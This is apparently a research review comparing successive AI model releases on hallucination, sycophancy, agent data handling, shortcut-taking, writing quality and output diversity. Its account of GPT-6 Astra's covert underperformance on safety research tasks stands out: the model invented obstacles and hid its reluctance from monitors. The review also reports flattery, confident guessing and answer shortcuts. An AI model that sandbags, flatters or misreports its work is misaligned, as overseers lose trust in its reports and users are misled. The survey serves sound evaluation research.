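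## Comparing successive versions of deployed models

Researchers found the drop in advice restraint from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 by running the same test on each release in a product line. Developers and outside groups have done the same for factual caution, tool use, flattery and several other properties. These comparisons cover the models people use, including the most capable ones, which training experiments rarely include. They detect drops well but provide little evidence about the causes.

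### What changes between releases

Successive releases can differ in size, data, training and how much they reason by default, so reasoning training is only one possible cause when a score drops.

A model's name may refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 got 49% right on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published a few months later, reports 54% for o3 on the same test. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of its live models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. The five-point difference is larger than many of the drops reported between different models.

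The tests also change between releases. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one in which the attacker adapts during the conversation, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI could still compare versions because it ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new benchmark, but outsiders can't continue the old series of scores.

Comparing two releases is more informative when they share a pretrained base model, because neither size nor pretraining data can then explain a drop between them. A third release shows whether the drop lasted. If the third model regains the property the second lost and is at least as capable as the second, the second model's gain in capability did not require the loss.

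### Factual caution from o1 to o3

PersonQA is an OpenAI test made up of questions about people, with publicly available answers. These are the 2025 results for three reasoning models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder (no definite answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI calls the middle column the hallucination rate but doesn't state its denominator. The published rates for right and wrong answers don't add up to 100%, so they can't both be shares of attempted answers. The table treats both as shares of all questions.

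On that reading, o3 gave more right answers than o1 and twice as many wrong ones. It attempted 92% of the questions, against o1's 63%, and for every 100 questions it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer is worth one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points.

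OpenAI also observed that o3 makes more claims overall, which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It said that explaining the difference between o1 and o3 would take more research.

The pattern fits the prediction that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing. But o1 is itself a reasoning model, OpenAI's first, so the comparison can't show that reasoning training in general makes models less cautious. SimpleQA results suggest it doesn't. On that test, o1 answered 44% of questions wrong, while the later card lists 52% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model that also got slightly fewer right. If anything, o1 was the more careful of the two, and the additional guessing came with its successors.

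The size of the increase from o1 to o3 depends heavily on the denominator. The same PersonQA answers give three different error rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 16% | 33% |
| Questions the model attempted | 25% | 36% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 30% | 80% |

The first rate is the chance that the model answers a random question wrongly. The second is the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. The third describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer, so it comes closest to measuring caution. Published reports call each of these a "hallucination rate", but comparing one kind with another is meaningless.

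### Factual caution after o3

OpenAI made fewer factual errors one of its main aims for GPT-5, and the next generation guessed much less, especially the smaller model. These are the SimpleQA results without web search, again as shares of all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

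For every 100 questions, the new small model attempted about 51 fewer than o4-mini and answered only two fewer correctly. Nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The two-point loss may still be real, since a model that stops guessing also loses the guesses that would have been correct.

OpenAI reports that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with web search available. A model could lower this rate by padding its answers with safe statements. OpenAI also counted whole responses, and 78% fewer contained a major factual error with GPT-5 Thinking than with o3. An AI grader checked the claims and agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time.

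The same card suggests a cause for the improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. When researchers removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave a deceptive response to 87% of the questions and GPT-5 Thinking to 9%. The improvement is in the behaviour that OpenAI rewarded, but other things also changed between the two models, so the card can't show how much of the improvement came from the new rewards.

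The GPT-5.4 card has no test of factual recall among its baseline safety evaluations, but an outside benchmark makes later comparisons possible. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six fields. Artificial Analysis, where they work, publishes two measures besides accuracy:

net score = % right − % wrong

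hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The second formula uses the third denominator in the o1 and o3 table, the questions that the model did not get right. The company's page summaries give accuracy and net score for the leading models, and the other two columns below follow from those:

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
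| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together, as they did from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 answered 65 of every 100 questions correctly and about 22 of the remaining 35 incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered 67 correctly and about 24 of the remaining 33 incorrectly. It also declined to answer less often, and its net score stayed the same because the extra wrong answers offset the extra correct ones. The published scores are whole numbers, which makes each hallucination rate uncertain by about four points. The listings also label the fallback models differently, so the settings may not have been identical.

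Part of such a rise comes from a smaller denominator. If Fable 5.1 had turned two refusals into right answers and made no new errors, its rate would still have risen from 63% to 67%.

Fable 5.2 did better in both respects. It was tested on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the revision is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's much higher score. Memorization is also unlikely to explain it, since models score almost identically on the public and private questions.

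Wrong answers also became less common in other product lines. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 20. It must therefore have answered at least 36% wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a net score of 33 and an accuracy of at most 56%, so it answered at most 23% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrongly, while similar reasoning puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra at no more than about 21%.

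By late 2026, two Gemini 4 models had a hallucination rate of 4%. The next lowest rate, 8%, came from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, so a low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful. The Gemini 4 models can probably answer far more questions than LFM3-1.7B, but neither had one of the three highest net scores on the revised test, which puts them at about 66% right at most. A user can choose between Fable 5.2, which got 79% right and 12% wrong, and a Gemini 4 model that gets fewer questions right but at most 4% wrong. Each of these model lines now makes fewer errors than it did a few releases ago, but developers still make different choices about when a model should guess.

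### Two drops that the next release reversed

Some drops in performance appeared in one release and had largely disappeared by the next. One such drop affected agents, which carry out tasks by calling outside services. These services often return data that the agent must pass on unchanged. A temporary download link, for example, may contain a long signature and expire after a minute. An agent that shortens the link, changes its punctuation or uses it too late will fail, even if it understood the task.

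Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, built 33 such tasks and ran each model three times on each. A program checks the time of every request and whether the data is unchanged, so the results don't depend on an AI judge. The following table shows three successive OpenAI releases. The figure for GPT-5.2 on exact copying is an average of the published task scores:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
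|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 tasks | 70.7% | 48.5% | 74.7% |
| Five tasks that mainly test exact copying | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The second row shows the steepest drop but rests on little evidence. Each model attempted five tasks three times, and GPT-5 completed 12 of its 15 runs, GPT-5.1 completed 7 and GPT-5.2 completed 13. Two tasks account for the whole decline, and GPT-5.1 failed every run of both. The runs are also far from independent, since a model usually gets the same result all three times it attempts a task.

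The full set of 33 tasks provides stronger evidence. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on 12 tasks, better on three and the same on 18. If each of the 15 differences had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. GPT-5.2 then matched or beat GPT-5 on ten of the 12 tasks where GPT-5.1 had done worse, and kept all three improvements.

According to Wang and colleagues, the three models share a pretrained base and differ only in later training. This makes the comparison unusually informative, because size and pretraining can't explain the differences in results. The researchers suspect that training for helpful, autonomous behaviour made the model less restrained, for example less likely to wait before trying again, but they could not test this from outside OpenAI. The models' default amount of reasoning might also have changed.

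Hints did little to restore the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It succeeded six times with no hint, eight times with a hint naming the type of failure, and five times with a misleading hint. The researchers think the hints provide useful information, but the best and worst conditions differ by only three successes. An instruction to hold back advice had a much clearer effect on GPT-5, so there is less reason to call GPT-5.1's drop suppression.

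The other drop was in Google's Gemini models and involved sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of honesty. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts that invite sycophancy. Some contain a false premise, some ask for approval of bad conduct, and others demand praise. In one prompt, the user claims to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wants to hear that it is a breakthrough. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

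Without extra instructions, the average was 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for generation 2.5 and 2.01 for generation 3.0. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.1 either side, so the peak in the middle is not sampling noise. The averages do cover different sets of models, because generation 2.0 had no Pro model in the study and the other two did. The Flash models allow a fairer comparison:

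| Average sycophancy score | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts and instructions | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Demands for praise, no extra instructions | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |

The same pattern appears within this one line, and most strongly when users demand praise.

A Gemini 3.0 model was both the main judge and one of the models tested, and it got the lowest score. The judge could have inflated scores for its own generation, but Keough found no sign of this in a statistical check, in which it scored generation 3.0 slightly more harshly than the others. DeepSeek V3, an outside judge, gave lower scores overall. The human check is weaker because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person.

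A short system instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average sycophancy score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, while a more elaborate reasoning procedure lowered it only to 1.42. The models could avoid flattery when told to, which suggests that this ability was suppressed rather than lost. Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the rise, since Google built thinking into its main models with generation 2.5, but generation 3.0 models also think and their scores were almost back to the earlier level.

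### Two drops in newer models

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in models' answers to difficult science problems. A model takes a shortcut when it uses another method in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. For instance, one model was asked to find six consecutive prime numbers with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size and tried nearby numbers until it found a set that fitted. A test that checks only the final answer gives full credit for this shortcut.

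The researchers gave successive versions of three product lines the same 289 problems. These are the shares of solutions that contained a shortcut, from the oldest version to the newest:

| Line | Versions | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5% → 39.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7% → 14.9% → 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3% → 43.2% → 20.4% → 35.2% |

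Each line had its own AI judge from a different developer. The same judge scored every version in a line, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. In the GPT and Gemini lines, each new version took shortcuts less often and was more accurate than the last. Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7 and was less accurate.

On a larger set of problems, Opus 4.7 took about 21 shortcuts per 100 problems, nine of which led to a right answer. Opus 4.8 took about 38, of which eight led to a right answer, so the whole increase was in shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Opus 4.8 seems to have solved fewer problems properly and guessed more often when stuck. Across the models in the study, the less accurate ones were also more likely to take a shortcut when they failed to find a proper solution.

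This drop isn't evidence of a tradeoff, because accuracy on the same problems also fell. Opus 4.8 may have improved at something else, such as programming, but the study doesn't measure that. On solutions that human experts had labelled, the panel of AI judges used for the larger set missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. However, the increase from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 appeared with every judge that Ren and colleagues tried.

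In a separate experiment, they told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. With the strictest wording, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of right answers reached by sound reasoning fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So models often take shortcuts when they have no proper solution, and many will decline instead if the instructions allow it.

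OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a more troubling drop. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI measured the problem with matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

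The matching matters because safety research might simply be harder. If the tasks under the two framings demand comparable work, difficulty can't explain why a model does better on one set. The comparison with the earlier model then works on the gaps:

change in gap = (16 − 10) − about 0 = about 6 percentage points

A general improvement or decline between the models would affect both framings and largely cancel out, so the calculation isolates the newer model's different treatment of safety work much better than comparing two overall scores would. GPT-6 Astra did better under the other framing, so it evidently had more ability than it used.

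OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but this doesn't identify a particular cause. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work was associated with ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many such cases. The failure was that the model hid its reluctance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

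This kind of monitoring depends partly on whether a model's written reasoning remains informative. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reading GPT-5.4's reasoning still revealed much more than watching its actions alone, though somewhat less than with GPT-5, and that the model had very little ability to disguise that reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), however, the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what they write when asked.

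### Averages that hide new errors

A release can also break things while its average improves. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that judge how well a passage of text answers a search query, a task that developers of search systems often give to AI. They kept the prompt and the passages fixed, changed only the model, and compared each judgment with a human label from 0 to 3. For any such upgrade,

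change in accuracy = newly right − newly wrong

so a small improvement can conceal a lot of movement in both directions. Here are three upgrades, with accuracy in per cent on two sets of queries:

| Upgrade | 2019 queries | 2020 queries | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 → 46.7 | 51.6 → 51.2 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8 → 54.1 | 58.8 → 62.0 | 5.7% |
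| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8 → 35.6 | 60.3 → 38.7 | 28.0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was about five points more accurate overall than the version before it, but it got wrong nearly six in every 100 judgments that the previous version had got right. It must therefore have corrected about 11 in every 100. The new errors are not visible in the average, but they matter to a company that has built its product around the old model's behaviour.

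Yu and colleagues describe the last column as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but their accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time. Getting 28% of those judgments wrong would lower accuracy by about 16 points, yet GPT-5 Mini was about 21 points less accurate. If the newly wrong judgments are 28% of the total, GPT-5 Mini failed on nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini got right.

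This apparently serious loss of ability disappeared when the researchers used a different prompt, which broke relevance down into a set of specific questions about each passage. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini on both sets of queries. Much of the drop therefore came from how the newer model responded to the original prompt, which other researchers had developed on earlier models.

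Averages can also combine different skills. On HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as GPT-5.2 (62.6% against 63.3%). But OpenAI reports that the newer model asked for much less background information, which helped when the user had already given enough detail and hurt when something important might be missing. GPT-5.4's answers were also about a quarter longer.

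### Which drops lasted

Most of GPT-5.1's failures with exact data disappeared in the next release, as did nearly all of the extra sycophancy in Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's small reasoning model went from guessing at almost every question to declining half of them in a single generation. These improvements are evidence against a necessary tradeoff only if the later models also kept the gains in reasoning. The shortcut study provides some evidence that they did, because GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5.1 on the study's science problems, and Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better scientific reasoning evidently did not require careless handling of data or more sycophancy.

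A later release may have had more training or better data, so a limit could still apply to models built with the same resources. This is less of a concern for the GPT-5 releases because they share a base model, though OpenAI may have put more resources into the later stages of training for GPT-5.2. Some apparent recoveries could also be due to chance, since the second of three equally good releases will score lowest a third of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the Gemini results, which have narrow intervals, but it could plausibly explain the results on the five exact-copying tasks.

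Other drops persisted in later versions. With the original relevance prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini was no better than GPT-5 Mini. Alibaba's small open models fell from 58% on the 2019 queries with Qwen2.5 to 43% with Qwen3 and 36% with Qwen3.5. GPT-5.2 still failed two of the 12 tasks on which GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, although GPT-5 had completed one of them only once in three runs and the other only twice.

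A lasting drop in performance is weak evidence of a true limit on what a model can do. GPT-5 Nano, also a reasoning model, did slightly better than the chat model GPT-4.1 Nano with the same relevance prompt, so switching to a reasoning model doesn't always cause this loss. Qwen3.5 did best of the five Qwen versions when the prompt split relevance into specific questions. A simpler explanation is that developers had no particular reason to preserve how their models responded to one research prompt.

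OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5 specifically to make fewer factual errors and to admit when it couldn't complete a task, and it improved sharply at both. The cases are few, and outsiders rarely learn what a developer tried to fix. Still, these cases suggest that whether a drop lasts depends less on how well the model reasons than on whether the developer measures the property and trains for it. The gap in GPT-6 Astra's safety work will be a good test of this, because OpenAI now knows about the gap and can measure it.

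## User complaints about writing and conversation, and what measurement finds

Users have often been the first to notice losses in clear prose and pleasant conversation, which are hard to test automatically. In 2025 and 2026, users repeatedly complained that new models reasoned better but wrote or conversed worse. Developers conceded some of this, and measurements support parts of it. It is much harder to establish whether reasoning training caused these losses.

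### What users reported and developers conceded

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew the older GPT-4o. Many users complained, mainly that the new model was cold, and OpenAI soon restored the old one. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded the company had botched the launch. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, written during the backlash, judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing.

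OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. The company said their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, Altman was asked why users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, a chat model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." He hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

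This is unusually direct evidence for the limited-effort explanation, but Altman gave no measurements, so the size of the drop is unknown. He also didn't say whether training for reasoning had itself harmed the writing, besides taking effort away from it.

In the summer of 2026, similar complaints centred on Anthropic's Claude models, whose style users called "Claudish". In a post on slhck.info (2026) dated 22 June, the writer complained that Claude, when editing a document, argued against points the text had never explained and used stock phrases such as "the prior runs the other way." The writer suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. By 20 August, the prose of Claude Opus 5 was the top complaint in two Claude forums, according to The Daily Claude (2026), and Anthropic released a "Concise" output style the same day. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected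 complaints from that week about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, including one from a user who said they had repeatedly asked Claude to rewrite its summaries in simpler language.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this in July, when its summary of Opus 5's safety tests described the model's responses in longer conversations as lengthier and more detailed than desirable.

Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, made the broadest version of the complaint. In a statement quoted by Fogarty (2026) in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?*, it claimed that models became worse at writing as they improved at coding and mathematics, because the rewards that help with code flatten voice and style. It also expects the big developers to favor coding over style whenever they have to choose. A choice of priorities would be easier to reverse than damage done by the rewards. The quoted statement includes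 no evidence of such damage, and Y Combinator made it while advertising for startups that would build a better writing model.

Later releases suggest that much of the problem was fixable. Every, a publication that tests new models, found Claude Fable 5.1's explanations easier to follow than Fable 5's, though the model still routinely exceeded requested word counts. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. Both releases also improved at difficult technical work. These are impressions from a few testers, some reported by the developer, but the complaints are also based on impressions.

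### What else produces such complaints

A user can be right that a service has become worse even if the model hasn't changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting and didn't restore it until 4 February. For those 25 days, which included Altman's town hall, users who chose that setting got less reasoning than before from a model with the same name.

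Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the default effort setting as high for its programming tool and medium for its chat site, so two people discussing "Fable 5.1" may have seen different behaviour.

Users sometimes get an answer from a different model than the one they selected. When paying ChatGPT users reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the service switched them to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 went to the less capable Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered.

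Usage limits and prices can also affect how users judge quality. In late August, The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) found users complaining about shorter answers alongside a rise in DeepSeek's prices and a limit on OpenAI's programming tool that one customer reached in under an hour. Those changes don't affect how well a model writes, but together they make people feel they are getting less for their money.

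Habit also contributes to complaints. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and rebelled when it changed. Some of the change was deliberate, because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship that some people had with GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reports that the safeguards were part of why those people disliked GPT-5.2. They had lost something they valued, but training on mathematics did not cause the loss.

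Finally, satisfied users post less than dissatisfied ones. Suppose a million people use a new model and 10% of them dislike it. If 2% of the unhappy users post about it and 0.1% of the happy ones do, there will be 2,000 complaints and 900 favourable posts, even though 90% of users are happy with the model.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, though Fortune estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. That share is a poor measure of how many people preferred it, because most users keep the default and may not have been able to select another model.

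User complaints are better for finding a possible drop in quality than for measuring it. The most useful complaints are specific enough to check, such as a reply that ignored a word limit. The AI Downside warns that users claim far too often that a model has become "dumber", and it quotes people who were happy with their model.

### What blind votes add

A blind preference vote avoids several of these problems. On LMArena, the best-known public site for such votes, a person enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The voter cannot favour a familiar name. Both models answer the same prompt at the same time, and usage limits don't affect the comparison. The voters also include both people who like the new model and people who don't.

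The site turns the votes into ratings. With the usual scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 30-point lead on the leaderboard wins about 54% of the time against the lower-ranked model, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. A new model can therefore rank clearly above an old one while nearly half of the votes between them go to the old one, so the ranking can be correct even if many users have valid complaints about the new model.

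In late March 2025, LMArena's voters ranked two chat models, the latest GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, above the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which were much better at competition mathematics. But another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in first place. GPT-5 also ranked first when it came out that August, just as ChatGPT users were demanding GPT-4o back. Voters evidently valued something that mathematics benchmarks don't measure, but they had no general dislike of reasoning models.

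OpenAI's own comparison of o3-pro with o3 is closer to a test of reasoning itself, because the two share an underlying model and o3-pro reasons for longer. Reviewers preferred o3-pro in every category tested, including writing help, and rated it higher for clarity. The result gives no sign that longer reasoning makes writing worse, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which model they were reading.

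Votes are also biased. People can recognize and prefer a familiar style even when the model's name is hidden, and they may reward flattery or confident errors. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. Most votes also follow a short exchange, so they may not reflect habits that become tiresome only after weeks of use.

### Measuring the prose

Another approach is to look for features that make text hard to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, did this with conversations, programming sessions and essays from 14 models. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading, including:

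- rare combinations of words
- long stacks of nouns
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- objects or ideas as the subjects of verbs that normally need a living one
- relative clauses that omit "that" or "which"

The researchers then translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model probably used it where a plainer alternative was available. Almost all the newer models overused rare word combinations by this measure, and most of the other features showed a similar pattern.

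Translation would also make a good novelist's prose plainer, so the models' writing has to be compared with human writing. All nine of the newer commercial and open models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. The human texts were film subtitles for chat, posts from an online question-and-answer site for programming, and student essays. Subtitles are unusually simple, which probably exaggerates the gap for chat.

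The most relevant result for reasoning training comes from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The effects were larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model, which resembled the leading commercial models. This is what one would expect if reasoning training made prose harder to read. But the evidence comes from a single family of released models, and the base model wrote only essays, so all three models can be compared on only one of the three kinds of text.

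Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code favours compressed language, because it rewards right answers whether or not a person can easily follow them. They tested part of this idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Many sentences could be correctly written in a shorter or longer form, for example with or without an optional "that". Without a second penalty for drifting from the original model, even a small length penalty made the model choose the shorter form over 98% of the time for the two "that" constructions in its training. The effect spread to similar constructions that were not in the training, but to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when the drift penalty was off.

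The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar as a side effect, but not that developers of leading models use a penalty that has this effect. It also can't explain the other half of the complaint about Opus 5, that its answers were too long. A reply can be too long and still have overly dense sentences, but the two faults may have different causes.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with AI rewrites that conveyed similar information. People read the rewrites in slightly less total time because they were shorter, but spent longer on each word. The more a model had shortened the original, the larger the increase per word tended to be. Slower reading per word may be acceptable in a short summary that takes less time overall, but a long reply in the same dense style doesn't save that time.

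Clark and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Users who complained about Opus 5 were therefore describing something at least partly present in the text, and Opus 5.5 has less of it.

### Are models' ideas becoming more alike?

Clear prose can still contain the same ideas as everyone else's. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different providers were giving more similar answers over time. They collected responses from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026.

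Each model answered two sets of prompts. The first was the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for original uses for a common object such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers used ten objects. The second was Infinity-Chat100, a set of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots for things such as stories, advice and ideas.

An embedding model converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. For models i and j answering prompt p, the distance is

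d = 1 − cos(x(i,p), x(j,p))

where x is the arrow for a response. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Patel and colleagues averaged this over all the prompts for each pair of models, and compared only models from different providers.

The researchers grouped the 27 months in which the models came out, in order, into nine bins of three. They compared models within the same bin, then fitted a straight line to see how the average distance changed from one bin to the next. To keep providers that had released many more models than others from dominating, they drew one model per provider in each bin, fitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times with new draws.

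| Prompts | Distance in the first bin | Distance in the last bin | Typical change per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Infinity-Chat100 | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

All 1,000 lines sloped downwards for both sets. The distance fell by at least a fifth on the creativity test but by only around 5% on the everyday prompts, where most of the decline occurred from 2025 onwards.

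The agreement among the 1,000 lines is limited evidence for the trend, because the draws varied which models represented each provider but always used the same prompts. It shows that the trend doesn't depend on a particular choice of models, but not that the trend would appear with ten other objects. The earliest bins also contain few models and strongly influence the slope. If a provider has only one model in a bin, every draw must include it, so the resampling can't show how much the result depends on that model.

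The study used one response per model for each prompt, which leaves two explanations open. Different models' typical answers may have become more alike, or each model may have become more repetitive. If s is the average similarity between two answers by the same model, assumed equal for both models, and c is the similarity between the two models' average answers, then

expected distance = 1 − s × c

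With s = 0.70 and c = 0.714, the distance is 0.50. If s rises to 0.84 and c stays the same, the distance falls to 0.40. The fall in this example is as large as the one on the creativity test, but it comes from more repetition within each model, and the models' average answers point in the same directions as before. With several responses per prompt, researchers could measure s and separate the two explanations.

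The creativity test, which showed the largest fall, has a further problem. The researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text. If newer models write lists of similar length, with similar headings and introductions, their texts may look more alike even when the ideas differ. The embedding model also cuts off everything after the first 256 or so word pieces by default, so the end of a long list may not have counted. Comparing the uses one by one would be a better test of originality.

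Greater distance isn't always better, either. Some early models may have produced unusual answers because they misunderstood the request. Those answers would score as distinctive on this measure, and fixing the misunderstanding would show up as a loss of variety.

Despite these problems, the study gives reasonable evidence that answers from different providers' models have become more alike on these prompts, especially on the creativity test. It provides almost no evidence on whether reasoning training is the cause, because it doesn't separate reasoning models from ordinary chat models. The later bins presumably contain more reasoning models, but the models could also have become more alike because, as Patel and colleagues point out, providers may share training data and techniques or train on each other's outputs.

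Some researchers found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's mathematical solutions. This would fit the trend if the narrowing extended to stories and ideas, but this study can't show that it does. A direct test would collect many responses to the same prompts from one open model before and after reasoning training.

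## Statistical patterns across many models

Across published benchmarks, models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest. This is only weak evidence against tradeoffs between reasoning and other abilities, because large differences in overall ability can hide a smaller conflict between particular skills.

### Most scores rise together

Epoch AI used rank correlation to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks order models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

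Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer one higher. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks that span so many years tend to show higher correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks also share only about five models.

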